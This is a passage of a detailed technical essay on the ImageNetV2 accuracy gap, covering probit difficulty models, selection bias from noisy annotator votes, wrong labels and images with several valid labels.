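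The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over all images. Now, Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below s − τ, which is the same as the probability that Z + τ falls below s. Since Z and τ are independent and normal, their sum is normal too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit scale undoes Φ and leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1). Writing this for both test sets and eliminating s gives

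probit(new accuracy) = u × probit(old accuracy) + v

u = √(σ_old² + 1) / √(σ_new² + 1)

v = (μ_old − μ_new) / √(σ_new² + 1)

This is a straight line, and a classifier's skill determines only where on the line it lies. If the new images are harder on average, v is negative. If they vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, u is 1 and every classifier drops by the same distance on the probit scale. Three networks come close to that:

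| Network | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old probit | New probit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The shift grows slightly with accuracy, so the best line through these three points has a slope of 0.94. Recht and colleagues plot their probit fit without giving its coefficients, but they list the accuracies behind it. A least-squares line through all 67 classifiers has a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.32, nearly the same as the line that Baek and colleagues fitted to 50 networks. The slope depends somewhat on the weakest classifiers. It rises to 0.97 without the three pre-neural methods, and to 0.99 when AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy are also excluded.

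In the difficulty model, a slope of 0.95 means the new images vary slightly more in difficulty than the old ones. If the old difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, the new ones would have a standard deviation of about 1.10 and a mean 0.47 higher. Other values for the old standard deviation fit equally well, because accuracies alone don't determine the scale of difficulty.

### What the slope can and can't rule out

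The slope in plain accuracy is 1.11 rather than 1 mostly because of the choice of scale, so it is weak evidence that better classifiers are more robust. If every network dropped by exactly 0.34 on the probit scale, AlexNet would fall from 56.5% to 43.0%, a loss of 13.5 points, and PNASNet would fall from 82.9% to 72.9%, a loss of 10.0. The line through the two would have a slope of 1.13 in plain accuracy, even though the images became harder by the same amount for both. The normal curve is highest in the middle, so the same probit shift lowers accuracy more near 50% than near 80%.

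This also weakens the argument against reuse, which was that the slope is above 1, while growing inflation would be expected to push it below 1. Uniformly harder images alone would give a slope of about 1.13 in this example and exactly 1 on the probit scale. The observed slopes are slightly lower in both cases, which is consistent with a little growing inflation.

Any inflation from test-set reuse must have been small, however. If PNASNet should have shifted by only 0.31, like AlexNet, its old score was about 1.2 points too high, while its total drop was 10.7 points. A wider spread of image difficulty would explain the same discrepancy without any inflation, and sampling error alone makes each shift uncertain by about 0.03. The models' ranking, which is the same on either scale, and the experiments that measured inflation directly are stronger evidence against reuse as the explanation.

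### Straight lines on other test sets

Later work found the same pattern in many more classifiers than the first 67. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that a straight line on the probit scale explains 99.6% of the variance in ImageNetV2 accuracy across 219 ImageNet classifiers. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, changing the training settings, the length of training or the amount of training data moved networks along the CIFAR-10 line without shifting it. If tuning had mainly raised scores on the old images by chance, carefully tuned networks should have fallen below the line.

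Accuracy on new images doesn't always follow a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original test set. On images of tissue from different hospitals, networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. With random noise added to CIFAR-10 images, a line explained 44% of the variance, rising to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. The tight line for ImageNetV2 therefore suggests a mild change that affects similar networks in similar ways.

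The linear trend doesn't show that difficulty follows a normal curve, because Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive approximate lines from the weaker assumption that a better classifier gets right nearly everything that a worse one does. They checked this assumption for 66 of the original classifiers. In every pair, the worse classifier was right and the better one wrong on less than 9% of the old images. In 76% of the pairs, this happened on less than 5% of them.

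Suppose three classifiers score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right on every image that a weaker one gets right. Then all three are right on 60% of the images, only the two better ones on another 10%, and only the best one on a further 10%. If the two groups of 10% grow or shrink by similar factors in a new test set, the middle classifier stays about halfway between the others, close to the line through them on a plot of new accuracy against old. It would fall far from that line only if the groups changed drastically, for example to 40% and 0%. On ImageNetV2, groups of this kind make up between about 0.7 and 1.4 times their old share of the images, give or take less than a percentage point.

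### What makes an image hard

The difficulty model doesn't specify what τ represents. Under the model, a photograph of a tiny, half-hidden dog and a clear photograph of a dog labeled "cat" are both hard. The difference s − τ works much like a margin, but the model doesn't specify whether it shrinks because of the embedding, the head or the label.

Difficulty also depends on how a classifier was trained. *Accuracy on the Line* tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10's ten classes without training them on any CIFAR-10 data. Nothing in their training should favour the old CIFAR-10 test images over the new ones. They lost less accuracy on the new images than ordinary CIFAR-10 networks did, but still lost some. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from training on data that resembles the old test set and partly from the new images being harder for current methods in general. The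 same explanation would fit the smaller losses of zero-shot classifiers on ImageNetV2, although nobody has measured the two parts there.

People may not find the new images harder. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the roughly 5% of images in each CIFAR-10 test set that were hardest for networks. On average, the students scored 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images than on the originals. This result is preliminary because it covers only 115 new images, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes are much harder for people. The two CIFAR-10 sets were also very hard to tell apart. A network trained to do so was right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

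Recht and colleagues suggest that object size, filters such as sepia or black and white, and unusual poses might explain the lower accuracy on ImageNetV2, but they did not test these causes. Their review of the images makes a large difference in object size less likely. They compared ten new images of each class with ten old ones on the same screen, and rejected new images that were blurry, badly obscured, heavily edited or showed only a small target object. They also replaced some pictures of great white sharks because about half of the new ones showed models or statues, far more than in the old set. Smaller differences in size or pose could remain, but published measurements of either across the two sets are hard to find.

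Some differences in content remain between the original ImageNet and ImageNetV2. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) presents an automated method that compares two collections of images and describes in words what is more common in one of them. In the class "dining table", ImageNetV2 has many more pictures of people posing for the camera. In "horizontal bar", it has more men's gymnastics, including photographs from the 2012 Olympics, which took place after the original collection had ended. The populations therefore differ, but different content does not necessarily make an image harder, and gymnasts on a horizontal bar may be among the easiest examples of that class.

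There is more direct evidence that clutter contributes. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, cite estimates that 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* attributes much of the accuracy gap to such images. The best-documented correlate of difficulty is selection frequency, which is not a visual property. Networks do worse on images that fewer crowd workers picked.

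## Selection bias from noisy annotator votes

Recht and colleagues built three versions of their new test set, which let them measure how much selection frequency matters. All three draw ten images per class from the same pool of Flickr candidates. MatchedFrequency, the version usually used as ImageNetV2, matches the original test set's distribution of selection frequencies. Threshold0.7 samples from images that at least 70% of workers had picked. TopImages contains the images with the highest selection frequencies in each class. The researchers checked every version by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

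The changes below are averages over their classifiers, in percentage points relative to the old set:

| Version | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs thus changes top-1 accuracy by 14 points. That is about the gap between the weakest and the best convolutional network in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy. Even AlexNet's accuracy rises from 44.0% on MatchedFrequency to 58.2% on TopImages.

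MatchedFrequency had slightly more support from the workers than the old set, which averaged 0.71, yet networks do almost 12 points worse on it.

### Same votes, different accuracy

Recht and colleagues also measured accuracy in each of the five selection-frequency bins they had used for matching. Images that 40% to 60% of workers picked are hard in both sets. Compared with their accuracy on the old set as a whole, networks score 10 to 15 points lower on the old images in this bin and about 30 points lower on the new ones.

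Even when old and new images have similar votes, networks do worse on the new ones. The difference is about 20 points in the middle bins and 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest. Either the new images are harder in some way that the workers' votes don't capture, or images with similar votes aren't necessarily similar. Engstrom and colleagues argue for the second.

An image's observed selection frequency is the share of a handful of workers who picked it, while its true selection frequency s is the share of all such workers who would pick it. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of s. If s is 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so neither five nor nine votes out of ten would be unusual.

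These errors are as likely to raise an image's score as to lower it, but they don't cancel out once somebody selects images by their scores. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the kept coins will have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

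The Flickr candidates resemble the pile of fair coins. They were raw search results, and Recht and colleagues had expected only about a tenth of them to be good enough. The old validation images had already passed a vote years earlier. In a pool with many weak images, more of the high scores come from weak images that were rated highly by chance. A Flickr image therefore has a lower expected s than an old image with the same observed score.

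### The bias in a worked example

Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to calculate the size of this effect, describing the true selection frequencies in each pool by a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, with a density at s proportional to s^(a−1) × (1−s)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). In their illustration, the frequencies follow Beta(2, 2) among Flickr images, with a mean of 0.5, and Beta(3, 2) among ImageNet images, with a mean of 0.6.

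Suppose k of n workers pick an image from a pool that follows Beta(a, b). By Bayes' rule, the expected value of its true selection frequency is

(k + a) / (n + a + b)

If seven of ten workers pick an image, this gives 9/14 (0.643) for a Flickr image and 10/15 (0.667) for an ImageNet image.

Now consider how to select Flickr images so that they resemble ImageNet. With perfect knowledge of s, one would accept each image with a probability proportional to the ratio of the two densities at s:

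12s²(1−s) / 6s(1−s) = 2s

An image with s = 0.9 would then have nine times the chance of an image with s = 0.1. But the selector sees only the votes, and has to use the ratio of how common each vote count is in the two pools. For ten voters, that ratio works out to (k + 2)/7. An image with true frequency s gets 10s votes on average, so its average weight is

(10s + 2) / 7

This line is flatter than 2s. At s = 0.1 the weight is 0.43 instead of 0.2, so very weak images get in at more than twice the proper rate. At s = 0.9 it is 1.57 instead of 1.8, so strong images get in too rarely. Multiplying the weight by the density of the Flickr pool gives the distribution of the matched set:

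p_matched(s) = 10/14 × p_ImageNet(s) + 4/14 × p_Flickr(s)

The matched set is therefore like a mix of 71% ImageNet images and 29% images from the unfiltered Flickr pool. Its mean is 10/14 × 0.6 + 4/14 × 0.5, or 0.571, instead of the intended 0.6. With n voters, the ImageNet share is n/(n+4) and the Flickr share is 4/(n+4). The mean rises to 0.591 with 40 voters but stays below 0.6 for any finite number.

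Detecting this bias requires new votes, because the procedure selects images so that their observed scores average exactly 0.6. A new group of voters would give the same images an average of 0.571. Similarly, ImageNetV2 could have an observed average of 0.73 and a true average below that of the old set.

### Asking 40 new workers

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the old validation set. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images: ten old images of a class, ten new ones, 22 other Flickr results for the class, and six images from other classes to check that workers were paying attention. Forty workers judged each grid, ten at each of four times in one week. None of them could see which dataset an image came from.

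The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, each with a margin of 0.1 points. The new set was therefore 4.5 points lower, although it had earlier appeared to be 2 points higher.

Both averages are well above the earlier 71% and 73%, so the two rounds of voting clearly differed. Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with a good record on earlier tasks, roughly doubled the pay and shuffled the images for each worker. Their grids also contained more good images. These changes should affect old and new images alike, since the workers judged them side by side. Discarding careless workers' votes changed the difference only from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

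Still, it would be better to find the bias in the votes that Recht and colleagues had actually used. Engstrom and colleagues looked for it there in three ways:

- They repeated the matching with fewer votes per image, by reweighting the Flickr candidates to the old set's observed selection frequencies. With ten votes the accuracy gap was about 12 points, and with five it was 14. Noisier votes thus produced a harder test set, and the gap was still shrinking at ten.
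- They used five votes per image to build a matched set and the remaining votes to check it. By the first five votes the new set averaged 0.71, the same as the old set, but by the held-out votes it averaged 0.69.
- They used four held-out votes to remove the weaker candidates, keeping images that at least two of the four workers had picked, and then matched as before with five other votes. The result had almost the same observed selection frequency as a set from the full pool, but accuracy was about 3 points higher. If matching worked perfectly, the quality of the starting pool would make no difference.

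Together with the new votes, these checks leave little doubt that the bias exists. Its size is harder to establish.

### Three estimates of what remains

The question is how a network would score on new images that had the old set's true selection frequencies. Let g(s) be the network's accuracy on new images with true frequency s, and p_old(s) the distribution of s in the old set. Then

adjusted accuracy = ∫ g(s) × p_old(s) ds

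The accuracy gap splits into two parts. The selection gap is the adjusted accuracy minus the actual accuracy on ImageNetV2. The remaining gap is the accuracy on the old set minus the adjusted accuracy. Across the more than 100 networks in this study, the two parts add up to 11.7 points on average. Since nobody can observe s, Engstrom and colleagues estimated the adjusted accuracy in three ways.

The naive estimate treats the observed share of the 40 workers who picked an image as its true selection frequency. It sorts the new images into 41 groups, from no votes to 40, measures accuracy in each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the old set. This raises the estimated accuracy on the new images by 6.0 points and leaves a gap of 5.7 points. Each group needs enough images for a stable average, and halving the number of images barely changed the result. But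 the estimate should still correct too little, because it uses the same kind of matching that caused the bias, with 40 voters instead of ten.

**Extrapolating to more voters.** The jackknife is a general statistical method for reducing bias that shrinks as a sample grows. One computes an estimate from all n voters, then recomputes it n times with a different voter left out each time, and combines the results:

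n × (estimate from n voters) − (n − 1) × (average estimate from n − 1 voters)

The jackknife removes the bias completely if the bias is exactly proportional to 1/n. In the worked example above, ten voters give a mean of 0.5714 and nine give 0.5692, so the jackknife gives 10 × 0.5714 − 9 × 0.5692, or 0.591. That is much closer to 0.6 but still too low, because the bias there is proportional to 1/(n+4). With the real votes, the adjusted accuracy also rises slightly faster than a 1/n rule predicts as voters are added, so the jackknife's remaining gap of 4.6 points is probably too large.

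The third approach models the true selection frequencies, which nobody can observe directly. Engstrom and colleagues described the frequencies in each test set by a mixture of three beta distributions, and treated an image's vote count as 40 independent draws with probability s, the image's true frequency. They chose the mixture that made the actual vote counts most likely. They then fitted g(s), the network's accuracy on images with true frequency s, as a smooth curve that reproduced its accuracy at each vote count once voting noise was added. The remaining gap was 3.6 ± 1.5 points, and the selection gap was 8.1 points.

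The last method depends on the curves having roughly the right form. The results were similar with fewer than half the voters and with more than four times as many parameters, so they are less likely to be due to a poor choice of curve.

The correction also lowers the slope of the line relating new to old accuracy from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a slope above 1 had counted as evidence against test-set reuse, and that the corrected slope is compatible with 1. It is also compatible with 1.07, which is roughly the slope we would see if every model's accuracy fell by the same 0.11 on the probit scale, or about 4 points at 76% accuracy.

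### How much weight the correction can bear

A difference of 4.5 points in average selection frequency can lower accuracy by 8.1 points only if accuracy rises steeply near the top of the frequency scale, where most images lie. Suppose the two sets differ only in that 30% of the images have a true frequency of 0.83 in the new set and 0.98 in the old one. The averages then differ by 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5 points. For accuracy to differ by 8.1 points, networks would have to be 27 points more accurate on the images at 0.98 than on those at 0.83.

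Such a steep rise is hard to observe directly because even 40 votes give a standard error of about 0.05 at s = 0.9. But the naive estimate attributes 6.0 points to selection without fitting any curve, so the dispute is mainly over the last 2 points.

The original votes leave more room for doubt. Matching with five of them leaves a gap of 14.0 points, and matching with ten leaves 12.2. If the bias were proportional to 1/n, an unlimited number of voters would reduce the gap only to about 10.4. This extrapolation probably overestimates the final gap. Applied to five and ten of the newly collected votes, where the gaps are 8.5 and 7.3, it predicts a final gap of 6.1, but the naive estimate with 40 votes is already down to 5.7. Its error on the original votes would have to be much larger for the final gap there to be 3.6.

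Engstrom and colleagues consider ten votes too few for such an extrapolation. In the original data, matching with ten votes removes 8.6 points of the gap, about twice as much as in the new data, so they expect the full correction to be larger too. However, the original data start from the whole Flickr pool, where the gap was 20.8 points, so there was also more to remove.

Other flaws in the model could mean that selection accounts for more than 8.1 points. The model treats votes as independent, so it leaves out the noise from some workers ticking generously and others sparingly, whatever the picture. The workers of 2010 to 2012 also probably judged by slightly different standards from those of 2018. An old image that scores well in the recent vote has satisfied both groups, so it may be a clearer example of its class than a new image with the same score. Correcting for this would require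 knowing more about how the earlier workers judged.

### Later work on the same gap

A direct reply to this analysis from the ImageNetV2 team is hard to find, but all four members contributed to a relevant study the same year. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs et al., 2020) found that trained human labellers did equally well on both test sets, while every network did worse on the new one. So if the new images are harder, they are harder for networks and perhaps for hurried crowd workers, but not for people who have studied the classes. This doesn't contradict the selection account, which only requires that low support from crowd workers correlate with network errors.

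Shankar and colleagues' result rules out the interpretation that the less popular images don't contain enough information for anyone to recognise the object. It doesn't show that networks would still lose 5 points or more on a perfectly matched set, because the study used the existing ImageNetV2 images, with whatever selection bias they have.

Selection bias may overlap with the effect of images with several valid labels, the explanation favoured in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, so one can't simply add the two contributions. Workers had instructions to ignore clutter, but a small labelled object in a busy scene is easy to overlook, so images with many objects may also get fewer votes. Reweighting by selection frequency would then remove some of the effect of multiple labels too. Measuring the overlap would require comparing the vote counts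 with the revised labels image by image, and no such comparison seems to be available.

Wrong labels overlap with difficulty in a similar way. Guo selected the ImageNetV2 images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models scored 23% on the full set of selected images and 45% on those whose labels human reviewers had confirmed, so wrong labels account for a good part of the apparent difficulty. But 45% is still far below the 72% the same models average on all of ImageNetV2, so many of the correctly labelled images are also hard.

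### What "explained" means

Engstrom and colleagues explain 8.1 of the 11.7 points by comparing ImageNetV2 with a hypothetical test set of new photographs that has the old set's true selection frequencies. A network with 76% accuracy on the old set and an average accuracy gap scores about 64% on ImageNetV2. By the parametric estimate, it would score about 72% on the hypothetical set. The difference of about 8 points is the explained part.

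The network still misclassifies 36 of every 100 images in the real ImageNetV2, but the correction changes how to interpret these errors. Without it, networks appear to lose 12 points on photographs just like the old ones. The corrected estimate attributes about 4 of those points to a loss on comparable photographs, while the other 8 seem to arise because selection bias made the new photographs harder on average.

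This is reassuring about whether the old scores were trustworthy, but it is a reason for caution for anyone who wants to use a classifier on photographs that no crowd has filtered, because the old test set was also selected for images with strong support from annotators. Recht and colleagues note that they could have built an even harder test set from correctly labelled Flickr photographs that more than half of the workers had picked on average. No level of filtering reveals a network's real accuracy, so a figure such as 76% always depends on how the images were chosen as well as on the network.

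The explanation also does not identify a visual cause. Workers may have hesitated over a picture because of the object's size or pose, or because the definition of the class was unclear. In their own round of voting, Recht and colleagues found that workers often confused the class "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails. The old images of that class had low selection frequencies as a result, which reflects the word's ambiguity more than anything in the photographs.

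### What selection bias predicts for embeddings

If the new set contains more hard-to-recognise photographs, the encoder receives different inputs, and its embeddings may change accordingly. Consider any score that one can compute for each image and then average, and let q(s) be its mean on images with true selection frequency s. If the sets differ only in their selection frequencies, the score drops by

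loss = ∫ q(s) × (p_old(s) − p_new(s)) ds

The loss is zero when q(s) is the same at every s, however different the two sets are, and it grows as q(s) rises more steeply. Whether selection bias predicts that "embeddings hold up" therefore depends on the score.

Scores that use class labels should fall. A photograph in which people barely recognise a terrier will often have an embedding some distance from those of typical terriers, and its nearest neighbours may belong to another breed. Replacing the classification head with a linear probe or a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) rule doesn't change the embedding. If k-NN accuracy stayed level on ImageNetV2, selection bias could explain that only if k-NN did almost equally well on images with high and low selection frequencies, which is unlikely.

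Top-5 accuracy, which considers several ranked labels, already shows the expected pattern. PNASNet has a top-5 error rate of 2.8% on TopImages, 3.8% on the old set and 9.9% on MatchedFrequency. The errors on images that fewer annotators selected are evidently not all close calls between the two highest-scoring classes, since the labelled class is more often missing from the top five.

Label-free scores should fall only if images that are hard to recognise are also hard for the label-free task. Suppose the task is to match a photograph with a slightly brightened copy among thousands of other images. A half-hidden terrier is probably about as easy to match as a clearly visible one, because the background, colours and layout all help. In the earlier example, 30% of the images moved from a true frequency of 0.98 to 0.83. If the matching score is 99% for images at 0.98 and 97% for images at 0.83,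 the overall score falls by 0.6 points, while top-1 accuracy falls by 8.1 points. The representation would then seem to hold up, but only because the matching task hardly depends on what makes these images difficult to recognise.

Other label-free measures could fall noticeably. Networks do agree less often on ImageNetV2, as selection bias would predict if unclear photographs lead different networks to different answers. Images of the same class may also be less similar to one another, although this measure uses the labels to group the images. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) describes an attempt to recreate ImageNet by using captions to select images from LAION, a large collection of web images. The selected images within a class were less similar to one another than those in ImageNet, and networks recognised fewer images in the classes with lower similarity.

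The explanation offered there is that ImageNet's workers looked at the pictures before accepting them, which favours typical examples of a class. Selecting images only by their text doesn't depend directly on how they look. ImageNetV2 lies between these cases, because workers did look at its images but noisy votes weakened the filter. Its classes should therefore be slightly more varied than ImageNet's, with embeddings spread more widely around each class average. LAION also differs from Flickr in other ways, so the size of the effect there can't be used to estimate its size in ImageNetV2.

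The three versions of the new test set can be used to check these predictions. They come from the same Flickr pool and contain the same number of images per class, so differences in gallery size can't distort the comparison. One would run a frozen encoder on all three and compute each score. If a label-free measure is as high on MatchedFrequency as on TopImages, where top-1 accuracy is 14 points higher, selection bias gives no reason to expect that measure to be lower on ImageNetV2 than on the old set, and any loss would need another cause. If the measure falls along with accuracy from TopImages to MatchedFrequency, it also depends on how recognisable the images are, and it should be lower on ImageNetV2 than on the old set.

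## Wrong labels and images with several correct labels

Some ImageNet labels are wrong, and others are only one of several correct answers. One validation image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff but no pier. In another image, labelled "picket fence", the fence is in the background behind a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown, which are also ImageNet classes. A network that predicts "suspension bridge" for the first image or "groom" for the second correctly identifies something in the picture, but both predictions count as errors in top-1 accuracy.

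If such images were much more common in ImageNetV2 than in the old validation set, accuracy would fall even for networks that recognised the new photographs as well as the old ones.

### How much damage wrong labels can do

Let e be the share of images with a wrong label, and let a be a network's accuracy on the correctly labelled images. Let b be the share of wrongly labelled images on which the network still gives the label on file. Then

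measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × b

The value of b is not zero, because networks trained on ImageNet learn some of its labelling mistakes and because some labels that annotators reject are correct.

If two test sets differ only in e, their measured accuracies differ by (a − b) times the difference in e. If a is 0.85 and b is 0.10, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowers measured accuracy by 0.75 points. A gap of 11.7 points would then require 11.7 / 0.75, or about 16 points more wrong labels. If 12% of the old labels are wrong, about 28% of the new ones would have to be.

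### Counting the wrong labels

Two projects have relabelled the whole validation set. For ReaL ("reassessed labels", 2020), crowd workers accepted or rejected classes that a group of models had proposed for each image. For ReImageNet (Volkov and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators labelled the images from scratch, drawing boxes around the objects that a viewer notices immediately. They could consult model predictions if they wanted to.

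Guo turned both into error rates by counting a label as wrong if the annotators had found neither its class nor a duplicate of that class under another name in the image. For ImageNetV2, Guo applied the same rule to a relabelling by Anzaku et al., whose annotators reviewed the proposals of a strong classifier. As a check, Guo used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to assess the labels of 400 randomly chosen new images. Guo counted the labels that both models classified as wrong, then corrected the total for the models' known error rates.

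| Test set | Source of the new labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old validation set | ReImageNet | 11.1% |
| Old validation set | ReaL | 15.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | Anzaku et al. | 11.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | Two AI judges | 13.1% |

No two of these figures differ by anywhere near 16 points. The largest increase, from 11.1% to 13.1%, would lower accuracy by 1.5 points under the assumptions above. The procedures of ReaL and Anzaku et al. are the most similar, and by their figures the new set has fewer wrong labels than the old one. That may be partly because Anzaku et al. showed annotators 20 proposals per image instead of eight, so the annotators had more chances to accept the dataset's label.

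These rates are rough. ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the label is right for only 86% of the old images, and only 6% of those images have a label that is wrong according to both. Sampling error alone makes the AI judges' estimate uncertain by about 6 points either way. The judges also found wrong labels on only 5.5% of the new images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which is hard to reconcile with 13.1% for the whole set, since a network's errors should include most of the wrongly labelled images. But even if the true rate on ImageNetV2 were 19%, the increase over ReImageNet's figure would be only half of what the explanation needs.

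Wrong labels seem far more important when one looks only at the images that networks get wrong. According to Guo, 27% of the ImageNetV2 images that one ResNet-50 misclassifies have a wrong label. The share rises to 43% for images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers miss and to 67% for images that all 66 miss, though the AI judges put the last figure at 53%. But that last group has only 726 images, so its wrong labels amount to less than 5% of the test set. In the old set, all 66 classifiers miss 1,892 images, and 61% of those have a wrong label, which is about 2.3% of the set. These mislabeled images can therefore contribute at most about 2.5 points to the accuracy gap between the two sets.

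### Splitting one network's errors

Guo's counts also let us divide ResNet-50's errors into those on wrongly labelled images and those on images with a valid label. The table uses ReImageNet for the old set and the labels by Anzaku et al. for the new one. All figures are percentages of the whole test set, excluding old images on which the annotators were unsure.

| ResNet-50's errors | Old set | ImageNetV2 | Increase |
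|---|---|---|---|
| Label on file is wrong | 6.5 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Label on file is valid | 17.0 | 26.8 | 9.8 |
| All errors | 23.5 | 36.8 | 13.3 |

Most of the additional errors are on images with valid labels. With every wrongly labelled image removed, ResNet-50's accuracy still drops by 11 points, from 80.8% to 69.5%.

The 3.5 points in the first row arise even though wrong labels are about equally common in the two sets. The network reproduces 41% of the wrong labels in the old set but only 16% of those in the new one. This may be because the old set shares systematic labelling mistakes with the training images, so a network that has learned those mistakes is marked correct for repeating them. The ReImageNet results for EVA-02, a strong network trained on ImageNet's labels, are consistent with this explanation. EVA-02's total score against the old labels is so high that it must give the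 rejected label on at least a third of the wrongly labelled images that contain some ImageNet class.

The other possibility is that ReImageNet's annotators rejected more labels that were right. The result depends on which relabelling is used. With ReaL, the curve that Guo fitted to many such screens implies that ResNet-50's errors on wrongly labelled images make up about 10% of both the old set and ImageNetV2. Wrong labels therefore account for between none and about a quarter of ResNet-50's accuracy gap.

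Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong. Among images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 give the same answer, they counted how often that answer conflicts with the reference labels. The rate was 4.7% on the old set with its corrected labels and 11.2% on ImageNetV2, and they attribute the difference to wrong labels in the new set. But the corrected labels allow any valid class, whereas ImageNetV2 has one label per image, so some of the 436 may be correct but incomplete. The estimate also doesn't compare the two sets' original labels, so it can't show that the newer ones are worse.

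### Counting images with several correct labels

Multi-label accuracy is the share of images for which a network's top answer is one of the image's valid classes. For a photo of a groom in front of a picket fence, either "groom" or "picket fence" counts as correct.

*Re-assessing ImageNet* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributed most of the accuracy gap to images with several valid labels. The 2025 revision, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, uses ReaL's labels for the old set. For ImageNetV2, it uses labels from Anzaku et al., an earlier project by some of the same researchers. By this count, about 48% of the new images have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the old ones, and 24% of the new images have three or more, compared with 4% of the old.

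The study compares 315 networks on top-1 accuracy, multi-label accuracy, and a new score called average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA), which measures how well a network finds all the valid labels. If an image has three valid labels, the network's three highest-scoring classes count as its answers. ASMA is the average of the scores for each group of images with the same number of labels.

| Score | Accuracy gap, in points | Networks with a gap below 1 point |
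|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | about 6 to 14 | 0 |
| Multi-label accuracy | 0 to 11 | 78 |
| ASMA | 0 to 6 | 4 |

The four networks in the last row belong to the VOLO family. Their training included a separate label for each patch of an image, which another network produced, so they learned from more than one label per photograph.

The study's conclusion that networks do "equally well or even better" on ImageNetV2 goes further than its results support. Three quarters of the networks lose at least a point of multi-label accuracy, and nearly all lose at least a point of ASMA. The study also reports that, for most label counts, the median subgroup score is lower on the new set than on old images with the same number of labels, and it acknowledges that the number of labels therefore can't explain the whole drop.

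### Different procedures for the two sets

More seriously, different people relabelled the two sets in different ways. ReaL's crowd workers chose from eight proposed labels per image. For ImageNetV2, two annotators reviewed 20 proposed labels per image, and five more experienced annotators then reviewed the 6,425 images on which the first two had disagreed or left out the original label. With more proposals and more review, annotators will find more valid labels, even in identical photographs.

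Even for the old test set, the share of images found to have several valid labels depends on the relabelling procedure. Volkov and colleagues list five relabellings of all or part of the set, which put that share at 11.0%, 14.9%, 18.3%, 21.6% and 33.3%. Using ReImageNet instead of ReaL for the old set shrinks the difference in this share between the old and new sets from 32 points to about 15.

Thorough relabelling also raises multi-label accuracy, because more answers count as correct. Suppose two sets of 100 photographs are equally difficult. In each set, a network predicts the labelled object for 75 photographs and, for another 15, a different ImageNet object that is also in the picture. A team that accepts all 15 of these other answers measures 90% accuracy, while a less thorough team that misses five of them measures 85%. If the thorough team relabelled only the new set and the other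 team relabelled the original, the network would appear 5 points more accurate on the new set. If the new set were in fact harder, this difference in labelling could hide a real loss of 5 points.

A smaller bias may work in the opposite direction. The study leaves out about 6% of the old images because ReaL's workers accepted no proposed label for them, but it leaves out only about 1% of the new images for the same reason. Images the workers couldn't agree on are probably hard, so leaving out more of them would raise accuracy on the old set and widen the gap. How far the two biases cancel is unknown.

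Even if the difference of 32 points were real, it would probably be too small to explain the gap of 11.7 points. Let d be the number of points by which top-1 accuracy is lower on images with several labels than on images with one. The additional images with several labels would lower accuracy by 0.32 × d, so d would have to be about 37 to produce the whole gap. *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, which relabelled 10,000 of the old images, found that d was about 10, which would explain about 3 points of the gap. The difference in accuracy is probably larger for images with many labels, and ImageNetV2 has more of those, but the average difference would have to be almost four times as large.

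### The subgroup score

ASMA also gives every label count the same weight, however few images have it. Both versions of the study use images with one to five labels, so each of the five groups makes up a fifth of the score. The old set has 39,394 images with one label and 161 with five, so one five-label image counts as much as about 245 single-label images. Equal weighting removes the effect of one set having more cluttered images, but the score is no longer a typical accuracy on either set. Comparing the sets this way also assumes that "three labels" means the same thing in both, which is doubtful when one team searched much harder than the other for additional labels.

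The formula in both versions also seems to conflict with the reported results. It goes through all 1,000 classes and counts the share on which the network's answer and the truth agree, including the many classes that are absent from both. Suppose an image has g valid labels and the network finds h of them with its g guesses. It then makes g − h wrong guesses and misses g − h valid labels, so the score is

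1 − 2(g − h) / 1000

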